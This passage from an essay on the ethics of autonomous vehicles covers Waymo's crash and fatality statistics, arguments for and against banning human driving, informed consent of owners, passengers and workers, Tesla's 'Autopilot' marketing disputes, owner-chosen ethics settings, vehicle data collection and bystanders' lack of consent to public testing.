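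Another complaint is that the average human drives an older car. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* calls for a comparison with new cars that have modern driver assistance. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo had already made one using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of all ages and 90% fewer than recent ones. Old cars therefore explain very little of the difference.

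The record covers city streets with almost no snow. The cars could also get help from remote staff, so the record does not show how a vehicle would perform without human support.

### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how much driving would provide enough. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

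If a fleet is exactly as deadly as American drivers were then, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the number of deaths per mile. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* reaches 3.0, which takes 275 million miles (3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109). Driving that far without a death would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers.

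In 2016 that distance looked unattainable, because a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed more than 12 years to cover it. Waymo's cars had driven almost that far in total by the end of June 2026. They covered about 100 million miles in the first half of that year, so at the same pace their total would have passed 350 million by early December.

But the 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and Waymo's were not. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another driver then hit the motorcyclist, who died. Neither Waymo seems to have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes people who died through somebody else's mistake.

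Waymo doesn't publish a separate total of deaths. It reports three crashes up to June 2026 in its category of serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. This limit doesn't cover any crashes that it marked as unknown or in which nothing touched its car.

A fleet that has had deaths can still pass the test, but it needs more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a criterion for fleets with up to ten fatal crashes, based on the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence. Requiring that rate to be no higher than 1.09 gives these distances:

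| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

If Waymo kept to its 2026 pace and nobody else died, it would reach 578 million miles with two deaths around the start of 2028. Two deaths in the 271 million miles driven so far is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, which is below the human rate, but the true rate could be as high as 2.3.

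The death rate for human drivers is also debatable. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022, which would reduce the distance that must be driven without a death to 224 million miles. Driverless Future argues for counting fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people, and gets 291 million. Neither change matters as much as the choice of roads. The national average includes fast rural roads where Waymo doesn't drive, so it may be too easy a standard for a city taxi.

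On the other hand, the comparison is too strict on Waymo in how it counts vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, yet each driver has crashed once in 100. The national rate divides deaths by the miles all vehicles drive, while Waymo's rate counts every death in a crash involving one of its cars but divides by Waymo's miles alone. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody has shown that they cancel out.

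More miles will not fully settle how safe these vehicles are, because their software keeps changing. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem says such calculations assume that nothing relevant changes between the miles already driven and those to come. The researcher prefers to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence already gained from design and testing. This seems the right way to treat Waymo's record. The large fall in serious injuries makes a higher death rate unlikely, although data on deaths alone could not show that.

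### When driving becomes the thing to forbid

In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that it is wrong to sell driverless cars while they remain more dangerous than human drivers. For the same safety reasons, they argue that it should be illegal for people to drive once driverless cars are safer for third parties.

The second half of the argument goes roughly like this:

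- People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not consented.
- The public accepts the danger of driving because it seems a necessary price for transport, and resents any danger beyond that. This is why laws against drunk driving are popular.
- When a machine can provide the same transport with less danger to others, a person who takes the wheel adds danger that nobody needs.
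- Therefore that person does wrong, and the law should eventually forbid it.

In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) compare driving an ordinary car instead of riding in a safer automated one to driving drunk instead of sober. They add that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination would also support making automated vehicles compulsory.

Sparrow and Howard expect courts to act first. A pedestrian hit by someone who had switched off a safer automated system could sue the driver for negligence. Victims could also sue manufacturers for fitting a steering wheel at all. Because people keep their cars for about a decade, Sparrow and Howard do not expect an immediate ban on all manual driving. They think the law is more likely to require new cars to drive themselves and have no manual option, or to forbid people to drive manually on public roads when their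 car could drive itself.

The argument for replacing human drivers with a safer machine is strong where its conditions hold, but at present they mostly don't. One condition is that the machine is available for the same journey. A nurse who leaves a village at five in the morning cannot take a driverless taxi that serves only Phoenix, and must still accept the danger of driving to work.

A second difficulty is that a machine can be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers, as Sparrow and Howard acknowledge. Suppose 100 drivers have 100 injury crashes in total. Ten reckless drivers cause 70, and the 90 careful drivers cause 30, or one crash for every three drivers. A machine that would have had 80 crashes over the same distance is safer than the average driver but more than twice as dangerous as a careful one. Everyone should switch if only the total number of crashes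 matters, but the careful drivers have a legitimate complaint if each person has a claim not to face extra danger for the benefit of others.

Sparrow and Howard reply that engineers will soon close the gap between the average driver and the best one, and that waiting for perfection would lead to many deaths. This is a good argument for allowing driverless cars, because a careful driver can decline to use one. It is a weaker argument for banning human driving, which would force that driver into a car that drives less safely than they do.

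Waymo's results make this less of a problem than it was in 2017. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than average, so they would have had 18 crashes in the example, fewer than the careful drivers. But real drivers may not fall into such clear groups. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Sparrow and Howard also have to explain why cars without speed limiters shouldn't already be banned, since limiters would save many lives. They answer that people see a limiter as a restriction and a self-driving system as an improvement, so the public will have less sympathy for those who refuse self-driving systems. This may well be right about politics, but it doesn't explain why the unnecessary risk of driving without a limiter is acceptable if the unnecessary risk of human driving is wrong. Anyone who accepts their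 principle should probably accept speed limiters too.

### Müller and Gogoll on compensation for risk

In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to argue that the risk in traffic is large enough to matter morally, and that people do not accept risks of that size without some compensation. They therefore reject a possible defence of driving, that the danger from one more careful driver is too small to matter.

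On this view, drivers endanger one another and get the ability to travel in return. If much safer cars can provide the same travel, manual driving puts everyone else at extra risk for little benefit beyond the driver's enjoyment. Müller and Gogoll conclude that once automated cars are significantly safer, the law should ban manually driven cars from regular traffic.

They recognise that many people love driving, and end by proposing a way to reconcile this with the ban. A ban limited to regular traffic would still let people drive on private tracks. Another compromise would be a car that lets a person steer but intervenes before a collision. If such a car proved as safe as a driverless one, the argument from risk would give no reason to forbid driving it.

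### Freedom, skill and dependence

The best-known opposing position comes from the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of fourteen experts led by Udo di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. Rule 2 of the 20 rules in its 2017 report, *Automated and Connected Driving*, allows the state to license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving. This agrees with the first half of Sparrow and Howard's argument.

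The Commission rejects making safer machines compulsory. Rule 6 says that introducing the technology may be ethically required if it can reduce harm. But it calls a legal duty to use fully automated transport "ethically questionable" if that duty makes people submit to technological imperatives. The supporting text says more firmly that a general gain in safety cannot by itself justify making these systems compulsory. People's freedom to use a technology includes being able not to use it.

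Rule 16 requires it to be clear whether a vehicle is driverless or has a driver who stays accountable and can override the system. The Commission does not require every vehicle to have an override. Where there is a driver, it defends that person's freedom to make unreasonable choices, such as exceeding an advisory speed limit. It states that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom", and leaves the balance between the two to democratic decision and fundamental rights.

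The Commission is less persuasive when it says people must keep the right to get into a car when they are tired, and compares a car that refuses to start with a robot that forces a patient to take medication. The patient is mainly risking his own health, while the tired driver may kill somebody else. A legal commentary on Justia (2016) notes that the case against regulation is strongest when people want to risk harm only to themselves, which makes driving an unusually poor example of a private freedom.

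The Commission also draws a comparison with vaccination elsewhere in its report, arguing that programming cars to minimise the number of victims may be acceptable because, like compulsory vaccination, it reduces the risk to everyone before anyone knows who will be harmed. Bhargava and Berkey would ask why this does not also justify compulsory automation. The Commission's best answer is probably that vaccination takes a few minutes, whereas a ban on driving would control a large part of daily life. That is a reason to require a much larger safety benefit before imposing a ban, but it doesn't rule out a ban if the benefit is large enough.

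Di Fabio later repeated that people should be able to decide whether to give up the steering wheel, according to CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020). Another member of the Commission, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, helped write a more detailed scheme for overrides. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, recommend an override that works at any time up to level 3. At level 4 it should work only when it does not undermine the car's safety, perhaps after a delay, because a sudden intervention can disrupt a manoeuvre the car has planned. They consider an override unnecessary at level 5, and they would restrict overrides for drivers who have been drinking.

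The argument from skill is that people who stop driving forget how, and others never learn. The Commission worries that society could then irreversibly lose the ability to act without the machines. Sparrow and Howard expect the same loss of skill, but use it as a reason to remove the human driver altogether. Whether the loss matters depends on what people need the skill for. Few city dwellers need to know how to drive a horse and cart, but people might badly need human drivers to evacuate a region during a long network failure.

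Dependence on automated systems is the more serious concern. A human driver's mistake usually affects one journey, whereas a software fault or cyberattack can affect a whole fleet at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. The Commission accepts this vulnerability as long as the risk is low and the state protects the systems. It objects more strongly to central control of all traffic if it would let someone track every road user, and says that better safety could not justify the loss of freedom. A government could reduce the danger by approving several independent systems and keeping some vehicles that people can drive. Requiring everyone to use one company's cars would increase the danger, however good that company's crash record.

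### Whether a choice is voluntary without an alternative

People can lose the option of a human driver even if no law bans driving. The Commission's rule 6 therefore also covers "practical inescapability". Its report warns that apparently voluntary schemes, such as insurance priced by how somebody drives, can have a similar effect to compulsion.

Sparrow and Howard describe how driverless cars could replace human drivers. Driverless cars should be cheaper to insure because they crash less, and cheaper to build once they need no steering wheel. Hire companies would prefer them, and insurers would offer lower prices to people who gave up driving. In *Driving Into the Future*, Hancock (2020) expects human driving to shrink to a few places where enthusiasts keep it up, much as hobbyists now run steam trains.

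If insurance cost €300 a year for a car that always drives itself and €1,500 for one that a person may drive, somebody on a good salary could afford the extra €1,200 to keep driving. A home carer who earns little might have to accept the self-driving car despite distrusting its software. Both would be legally free to refuse it, but the carer would have little freedom to do so in practice.

The reason for the higher premium also matters. If manual drivers cause €1,200 more harm a year, the premium makes them pay for damage that others would otherwise bear, which is hard to call coercion. If an insurer raises the price further to steer people towards a partner company's cars, the complaint of coercion is much stronger. A regulator could check by requiring insurers to justify the difference with claims data. The carer might still be unable to afford to drive. That would be a reason to help her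 with transport costs, but not necessarily to make others subsidise a more dangerous way of travelling.

The consent problem is more acute on public transport. If a town replaces the drivers on its only bus route with software, a passenger without a car must ride the automated bus or stay at home. Even if she fully understands all the relevant information, she is not free to refuse in any useful sense, so her use of the bus does not meet even the weak consent requirement.

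One might reply that bus passengers never chose their human driver either, since they have always had to accept whoever the company employed. Similarly, almost nobody can now choose a lift with an attendant. The Commission mentions the change to electronic lifts, which eliminated jobs and frightened people but gave them one of the safest forms of transport. A person in a wheelchair on the tenth floor has no alternative to that lift, yet most people do not think anybody has wronged that person.

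This reply shows that a service can be acceptable without being voluntary. A town that leaves passengers no alternative cannot rely on their consent, so it has to justify the service with good evidence of safety, a public decision that voters can reverse, and somebody who answers for failures. It could also keep some human-driven buses for a few years, or put an attendant on board for passengers who are afraid to travel alone. A taxi market needs less intervention while human drivers still offer rides at similar prices, but a city that wants to preserve that choice would have to monitor those prices.

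### People who cannot drive

So far, freedom has mostly meant the freedom of people who can drive. Someone who is blind, has epilepsy or is too young for a licence has no control of a car to give up. The Ethics Commission counts their access to the roads among the main benefits of self-driving cars, because it could help people with reduced mobility take part in society.

A rule that someone on board must be able to take over can prevent people who cannot drive from using autonomous cars by themselves. Lütge and colleagues argue against overrides at level 5 partly because fitting the car for a human driver could exclude elderly and disabled people, the young and anyone without a licence. The rule is less restrictive if a paid driver can fill this role. A blind passenger could then travel without a companion, but would have to pay for the driver's time and could travel only when one was available,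 as with a taxi today. A remote driver would leave the seat free but would still cost money. A button that brings the car to a safe stop excludes far fewer people than a steering wheel, provided passengers can find and press it.

*Semi-Autonomous Vehicles as a Cognitive Assistive Device for Older Adults* suggests that partial automation could let older people keep driving for longer. This is plausible for a system that brakes when the driver misses a hazard, but more doubtful for one that drives most of the way and then requires the driver to take over quickly. An older driver whose attention or reactions are failing may be the person least able to do that. She may be safer, and have more freedom, in a car that never needs her to drive.

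A driverless taxi is not necessarily accessible. A wheelchair user may need both a ramp and an attendant, and a person with dementia may need help finding the right door. A company that replaces its drivers with software may take away the part of the service these passengers relied on most. A city could require a share of the fleet to have ramps and to carry an attendant on request.

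## Informed choice by owners and passengers

Somebody with another way home is free to refuse a driverless taxi, but may accept it without knowing much about it. Under the weak consent requirement, owners and passengers of autonomous vehicles must also know the relevant facts, which depend on their role.

### What four people need to know

Suppose one person is buying a car with level 2 driver assistance, another is hailing a driverless taxi, a third is a child about to travel in a similar taxi, and a fourth is an employee whose company has assigned them to supervise a test vehicle. A parent decides for the child, so the child's column lists what the parent needs to know.

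| | Car buyer | Taxi passenger | Child passenger | Assigned worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Where the system fails, such as on faded lane markings | The area served, and what weather stops the service | Where the child could end up if the trip is cut short | Known faults, and any safety systems the company has switched off |
| Duties | Watch the road all the time | Wear a seat belt | Fit the right seat and have someone meet the child | What to watch for, and how long between breaks |
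| Who can intervene | Only the driver | Remote staff, mostly by giving the car advice | Who can speak to the child during the trip | The worker, and anyone who can stop the vehicle remotely |
| What is recorded | Location, driving and perhaps the driver's face | The route and video of the cabin | The same, and who can see it | The worker's face and eyes, and whether managers or courts may use the video |
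| How to stop and leave | Brake, steer or switch the system off | Where the stop button is and when the doors unlock | Whether the child can use the button safely | How to take over, and how to refuse a shift |

Buyers have a lot to learn and often get little help. The EESC notes that ordinary driving lessons leave out modern assistance systems, and it wants carmakers and municipalities to offer courses. Lütge and colleagues propose that companies teach drivers what the system is for, how to switch it on and off, and when it may fail. They also suggest a training mode for the first few kilometres, which could help people who borrow the car or buy it second-hand, since they never meet the dealer.

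The Open Roboethics Institute's *Public Perception and Ethics of Implementing Cars with Automated Features* (2018) reports interviews with 23 Canadian drivers. Most wanted to know what an automated feature did and when it would activate, but didn't need to know how it worked. Their knowledge was patchy, and some listed the rear-view camera as an automated feature. The sample was small and mostly young, but the preference seems sensible. A driver can use an automatic braking system well without understanding radar, as long as they know the system may miss a stationary lorry.

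The taxi passenger needs less information because they don't have to drive, but they need it before the car arrives. If the company waits until then to explain the service, the passenger may have to decide whether to use it while standing in the rain with a suitcase.

A parent can agree to a ride on behalf of a six-year-old, but that does not make the child able to judge whether it is safe to get out beside a fast road. Teenagers are a harder case. In 2025 Waymo began letting 14- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix ride alone, using accounts linked to a parent's. Medical researchers usually ask older children, as well as their parents, for agreement, and a taxi company could do the same. If a fifteen-year-old is frightened of the car, that is a good reason not to put them in it, even if a well-informed parent has agreed.

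The worker may be the best informed of the four but the least free to refuse. Turning up for a shift is weak evidence of consent if refusing it would mean losing a week's wages. The employer should therefore have to justify the assignment in other ways, such as by providing short shifts, proper training and a right to refuse an unsafe vehicle without losing pay. Workers can also bargain collectively, and the European Economic and Social Committee wants employers and unions to negotiate agreements on automation in road transport. Safety drivers should also know that a court may hold them personally responsible for a crash, as the prosecution of Rafaela Vasquez showed.

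### What a name does to a driver

A buyer usually sees a system's name long before its manual. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a 2018 telephone survey that asked 2,005 American drivers about five level 2 systems then on sale. Researchers gave each driver two of the names at random, without the brand or any description, so about 800 people answered for each name.

According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other four names. Those four included Cadillac's Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers to put their hands back on the wheel. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. Many people had probably heard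 of Tesla's Autopilot by then, so the answers may partly reflect its reputation.

The best evidence of what people do on the road, which a survey cannot show, comes from the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020). Jeremiah Singer and James Jenness recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, who had never driven a car with a level 2 system. Half heard a briefing on "AutonoDrive" that stressed convenience and what the system could do, and the other half heard one on "DriveAssist" that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to Super Cruise, and both briefings were accurate and included the important safety information.

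The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the car would respond to a construction worker standing in the road, although the training materials said it would not. Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher beside them. The AutonoDrive group kept their hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals for longer, and they were more likely to take five seconds or more to respond when the system switched off unexpectedly. At the road's limit of 60 miles per hour, a car covers 134 metres in five seconds. Many of the misunderstandings remained after the drive, and some had grown.

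Because Singer and Jenness changed the name and the emphasis together, their result doesn't show how much the name contributed. But it is a problem for any company whose defence is that the warnings were in the manual, because many of these drivers formed the wrong idea even though they had received the relevant facts only a short time earlier.

Training helps somewhat. In another IIHS study, 80 people watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes. Most of those without training could not tell from the dashboard when the car had stopped keeping itself in lane. Many of those given a short briefing could tell, but often they couldn't explain why lane-keeping had stopped.

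### California's case against Tesla

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, objected to Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a sentence Tesla had used since May 2021, describing trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves then, and the DMV says they still cannot.

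In June 2024, an administrative judge refused Tesla's request to dismiss the case, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge found that Tesla had broken state law and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars for 30 days each.

The department accepted the findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for a month. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences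 (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

By then, Tesla had asked a Los Angeles court to set the order aside, Konnath (2026) reports in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. The company argues, among other things, that the department never proved consumers were confused, according to Particle News' *Tesla sues California DMV to overturn false advertiser ruling*. There were no reports of a ruling by late 2026. The IIHS survey is reasonable evidence that the name misled many people, though it doesn't show what Tesla buyers believed after reading the warnings.

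Buyers have had less success. In a separate case, Californians accuse Tesla of falsely advertising that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a group because it was unclear which buyers had seen the statement (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false, and the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

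Two buyers of the same car may have read quite different things about it, so how well informed each one was is an individual matter. But few buyers will think it worth the cost to prove this alone, which is a good reason for regulators to police the wording of what buyers read.

Tesla now sells its "Full Self-Driving" system in China as "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to Electrek's *Tesla now calls FSD Tesla Assisted Driving in China* (2026). In October 2026 it adopted the name "Assisted Driving" in several European countries, where regulators had found the old name misleading, according to The News International's *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (2026). Its American website still called the system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

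Britain will go further from 7 January 2027, when businesses may use eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous", only for vehicles authorised as self-driving, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026). Businesses may still call a single feature, such as emergency braking, "automated". A second offence covers any other marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. It would apply to terms such as "robotaxi" and "AI driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles*. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

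The broader offence is more useful, because a ban on eight words would not stop an advertisement that showed a driver reading a novel at the wheel.

### Should owners choose the car's ethics?

Even a buyer who fully understands a car may have no say in how it behaves around people. Jason Millar, a Canadian philosopher and engineer, thinks owners should have some say, and he borrows the idea of informed consent from medicine.

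In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), Millar imagines a car about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in its path. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. The engineers know most about the brakes, but this doesn't qualify them to decide whether the passenger should die. Similarly, a cancer specialist knows most about chemotherapy but may not impose it on a patient who would rather have a few good months at home. Millar considers it paternalistic for the engineers to program an answer without asking. He would have the company explain the choice to the owner, ask for a decision and design the car to follow it. In later work he calls for user input in hard moral cases, and for design choices to be proportionate to what is at stake.

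In 2014, a robot-ethics group polled its readers about the tunnel problem. 44% said the passenger should decide, 33% preferred lawmakers, and 12% chose the manufacturer or designers. The respondents had chosen to visit a robotics website, so the poll is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

In *Wired* in 2014, the philosopher Patrick Lin called adjustable ethics settings a terrible idea. A car owner's setting can put other people's lives at risk, whereas a patient who refuses chemotherapy mainly risks their own. Lin also thought that an owner who chose in advance whom the car should hit would be heavily responsible for the result, and that manufacturers might welcome the chance to shift blame to customers.

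Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), argue that letting owners choose their cars' ethics settings would leave everyone worse off. Suppose each owner can set the car either to minimise total harm or to protect its own passengers. The table gives invented figures for an owner's yearly risk, per million, of dying in a situation where these two aims conflict.

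| | Everyone else minimises harm | Everyone else protects themselves |
|---|---|---|
| You minimise harm | 4 | 7 |
| You protect yourself | 3 | 6 |

You are safer if your car protects you, whatever other owners choose. Since everyone else can reason the same way, every car ends up set to protect its own occupants, and everybody faces a risk of 6 instead of 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the law should require every car to use the same setting, one that minimises total harm.

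Millar replied to Lin in the same magazine. He accepted that settings would move some responsibility to the owner, but thought this appropriate if the company had properly informed and asked the owner, since patients also take responsibility for their medical decisions. This addresses Lin's worry about blame better than it addresses the lack of consent from the child in the tunnel.

The medical model, if followed consistently, can also apply to the case of the child. Patients may refuse treatment, but they may not have a surgeon take a stranger's kidney. By analogy, an owner could tell the car to accept more risk to its owner in order to spare others, but not the reverse. Choices that shift risk to other people would need a public rule. This proposal is narrower than the one Millar wanted, but Gogoll and Müller have less reason to oppose it.

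Dilemmas such as a child in a tunnel are rare, and ordinary driving style probably matters more. A Tesla update in early 2026 introduced speed profiles ranging from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which alter how aggressively the car changes lanes and handles traffic, as Tesla North's *Tesla Rebrands Autopilot Features in New 2026.2.9 Software Update* (2026) reports. These profiles are in effect an ethics setting, because the owner may arrive a few minutes earlier while the driver in the next lane bears part of the risk. A regulator could let owners choose a profile but limit how closely any profile lets the car cut in.

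### Making consent a claim that needs evidence

In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) propose a way to make companies prove that their customers have consented, rather than simply say so.

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that engineers use to show that something dangerous is acceptably safe. Britain's offshore industry adopted such cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. An engineer begins with a broad claim, such as "this platform is safe to operate", and divides it into narrower claims until a piece of evidence can support each one. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can then see which part to dispute.

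Porter and colleagues set out an ethical argument whose top claim is that nobody affected by a system could reasonably reject the decision to use it. One branch concerns human autonomy and includes the claim that people give informed consent, meaning that they have the relevant information and a real chance to agree or opt out. Developers would have to consult the people affected, early in the design and again before launch, to find out what information those people need.

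A company cannot treat a signature alone as consent, because related claims must also hold. The system must not deceive people or pressure them unduly into a choice, and it must respond to reasons they would endorse. In the paper's example, someone riding alone at night might not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party. People must also be able to stop the vehicle in practice, which requires time, knowledge and controls within reach.

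Suppose a taxi company reports that all its passengers have pressed "agree". An assessor asks for better evidence, so the company tests 500 first-time riders. Of these, 460 know that nobody is driving, but only 310 can find the stop button within ten seconds. The company can no longer claim that its passengers know how to end a trip, and it now knows that it should move the button.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an imaginary taxi service but leave open how much evidence is enough. A company that writes its own case will also tend to choose flattering evidence, so someone independent needs to check the case. Porter and colleagues accept that trustworthy regulators may consent on behalf of people who can't feasibly be asked. That is reasonable for some groups, but a taxi company can ask its passengers directly and shouldn't substitute the regulator's approval for their consent.

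Even good evidence of consent would not complete the argument, because Porter and colleagues also require benefits and risks to be distributed fairly. For example, taxi drivers who lose their work should receive some benefit or meaningful compensation, such as retraining.

### What the car records

Passengers who knowingly board a driverless taxi still can't see where its recordings go. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting drivers' locations, as often as every three seconds, and selling data about their driving without their informed consent. Some of the data reached companies that supply reports to insurers. General Motors settled the case.

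In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission addressed data consent in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report with 20 recommendations. The group wants companies to go beyond "take it or leave it" agreements and offer choices that people can revisit as circumstances change. It would use competition and consumer law to ensure people have real alternatives. It also wants industry standards that protect people well without relying on consent alone, which is wise because most people pay little attention to these agreements.

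A single consent to every use of their data doesn't fit what people want. The Canadian drivers whom the Open Roboethics Institute interviewed were happy for companies to use their data to make driving safer. They were distressed by its use for law enforcement, crash investigation or convenience features, and wanted to be able to opt out.

Companies could easily let owners share braking data with engineers but keep location data from advertisers. Some recording, however, should not be optional. A camera that checks whether a level 2 driver is watching the road also protects the cyclist ahead, and crash investigators need to know whether the software or the person was driving. For these uses, the law should limit what companies keep, how long they keep it and who sees it, rather than require them to ask for consent that people cannot refuse.

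An owner can't consent on behalf of every adult who gets into the car. A worker's signature is weak evidence of consent, since European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually give free consent to their employer.

### The "agree" button

In practice, most people consent by accepting terms and conditions on a screen. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. The terms of service would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Nearly all missed a clause that gave the company their first-born child as payment. Car buyers may read more carefully, but that is not a safe assumption. Long terms can meet the disclosure requirement of consent while making people less likely to understand what they are agreeing to.

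A software update can change a car after its owner has agreed to use it. The Tesla update that added the speed profiles also renamed "Navigate on Autopilot" as "Navigate on Autosteer". A short notice is enough for a new name, but if an update changes how the car drives or what the driver must do, the owner should get a new explanation and a chance to keep the old behaviour. Safety repairs should be an exception to that choice, because an owner who refuses one exposes other road users to the fault.

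Owners have a freer choice when refusing costs them less. In February 2026 Tesla stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a single payment of $8,000 and offered it only by subscription, at $99 a month, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). A subscriber who dislikes an update can cancel and lose at most a month's fee, much less than someone who gives up software they paid $8,000 for. In this respect the subscription makes consent more meaningful, although it costs more than the old price after about 81 months. But Tesla had also withdrawn Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada, which pushed owners who wanted more assistance towards the subscription.

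In 2023, Tesla warned in its privacy notice that a car might lose functions or even stop working if its owner opted out of data collection. An owner who has already spent $40,000 on the car hardly has a free choice about sharing data.

A better procedure could be short. The facts in the first table would fit on one or two screens, and new drivers could answer a few questions about them before being allowed to switch on the system. Anyone who answered that the car will watch the road for them would see the explanation again and have to drive without the system until they answered correctly.

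## People on the road who never agreed

A driverless taxi company can ask its passengers for consent, but it doesn't ask the cyclist in the next lane. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analyses comments that San Francisco residents sent to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid driverless rides. Several residents called themselves guinea pigs or lab rats, and one wrote, "We did not consent to this," which was literally true. People who write to a regulator may not be typical of their city.

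### Why nobody can ask a whole street

A company doesn't know in advance whom its cars will meet, and a car and an oncoming cyclist pass each other within seconds, too quickly for the company to explain anything. A cyclist who did refuse would have to leave the street, and if the cars ran everywhere, she would have to stay at home.

Suppose 99% of a city's people are happy to meet driverless cars, and a driverless taxi passes 500 people on one trip. If their opinions are independent, the chance that all 500 agree is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Requiring everyone's consent would block nearly every trip, even in a city that strongly favoured the cars. A register of objectors would not solve this, because the cars would have to recognise each objector from a distance, and would therefore track the people who least want to deal with them.

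Researchers can easily get consent when they choose who takes part. In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), 32 people learned the purpose of the study and gave their consent before taking turns as passenger and pedestrian at a crossing. A host can also ask a visitor for consent before switching on a robot with a camera. On a street, nobody chooses who walks by, and there is no host to ask for their consent.

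### Public testing as a medical trial

Jason Millar, who wanted car owners to choose their cars' ethics settings, has also applied medical ethics to bystanders. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, begin with the Covid-19 pandemic. Even when people were desperate for a vaccine, they would have thought it grossly irresponsible to release one widely and test its safety at the same time. The argument then goes roughly like this:

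- Some technologies pose significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing when somebody uses them. Millar and Heppner call these "safety-critical".
- When the technology is a drug or vaccine, strict rules protect the people on whom researchers test it.
- Automated driving systems are also safety-critical, and companies test them on public roads with few such rules.
- Nothing about the two technologies justifies protecting one group of test subjects and not the other.
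- Therefore the people around a test vehicle deserve similar protections.

Millar and Heppner's definition covers harm from normal use as well as from failures, and it applies whatever the maker calls the product. Carmakers tend to class lane keeping and hands-free driving as convenience features. Tesla has for years labelled many of its driving features "beta" (test versions), so Millar and Heppner conclude that it is by definition testing most of them on public roads. Pedestrians in the car's path have not agreed to this, even in the limited sense that the driver has by switching the system on.

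They borrow three principles from medicine. The first is informed consent, which would require a company at least to tell people they are subjects of an experiment, describe its nature and purpose, explain the foreseeable risks, and give them a meaningful chance to opt out.

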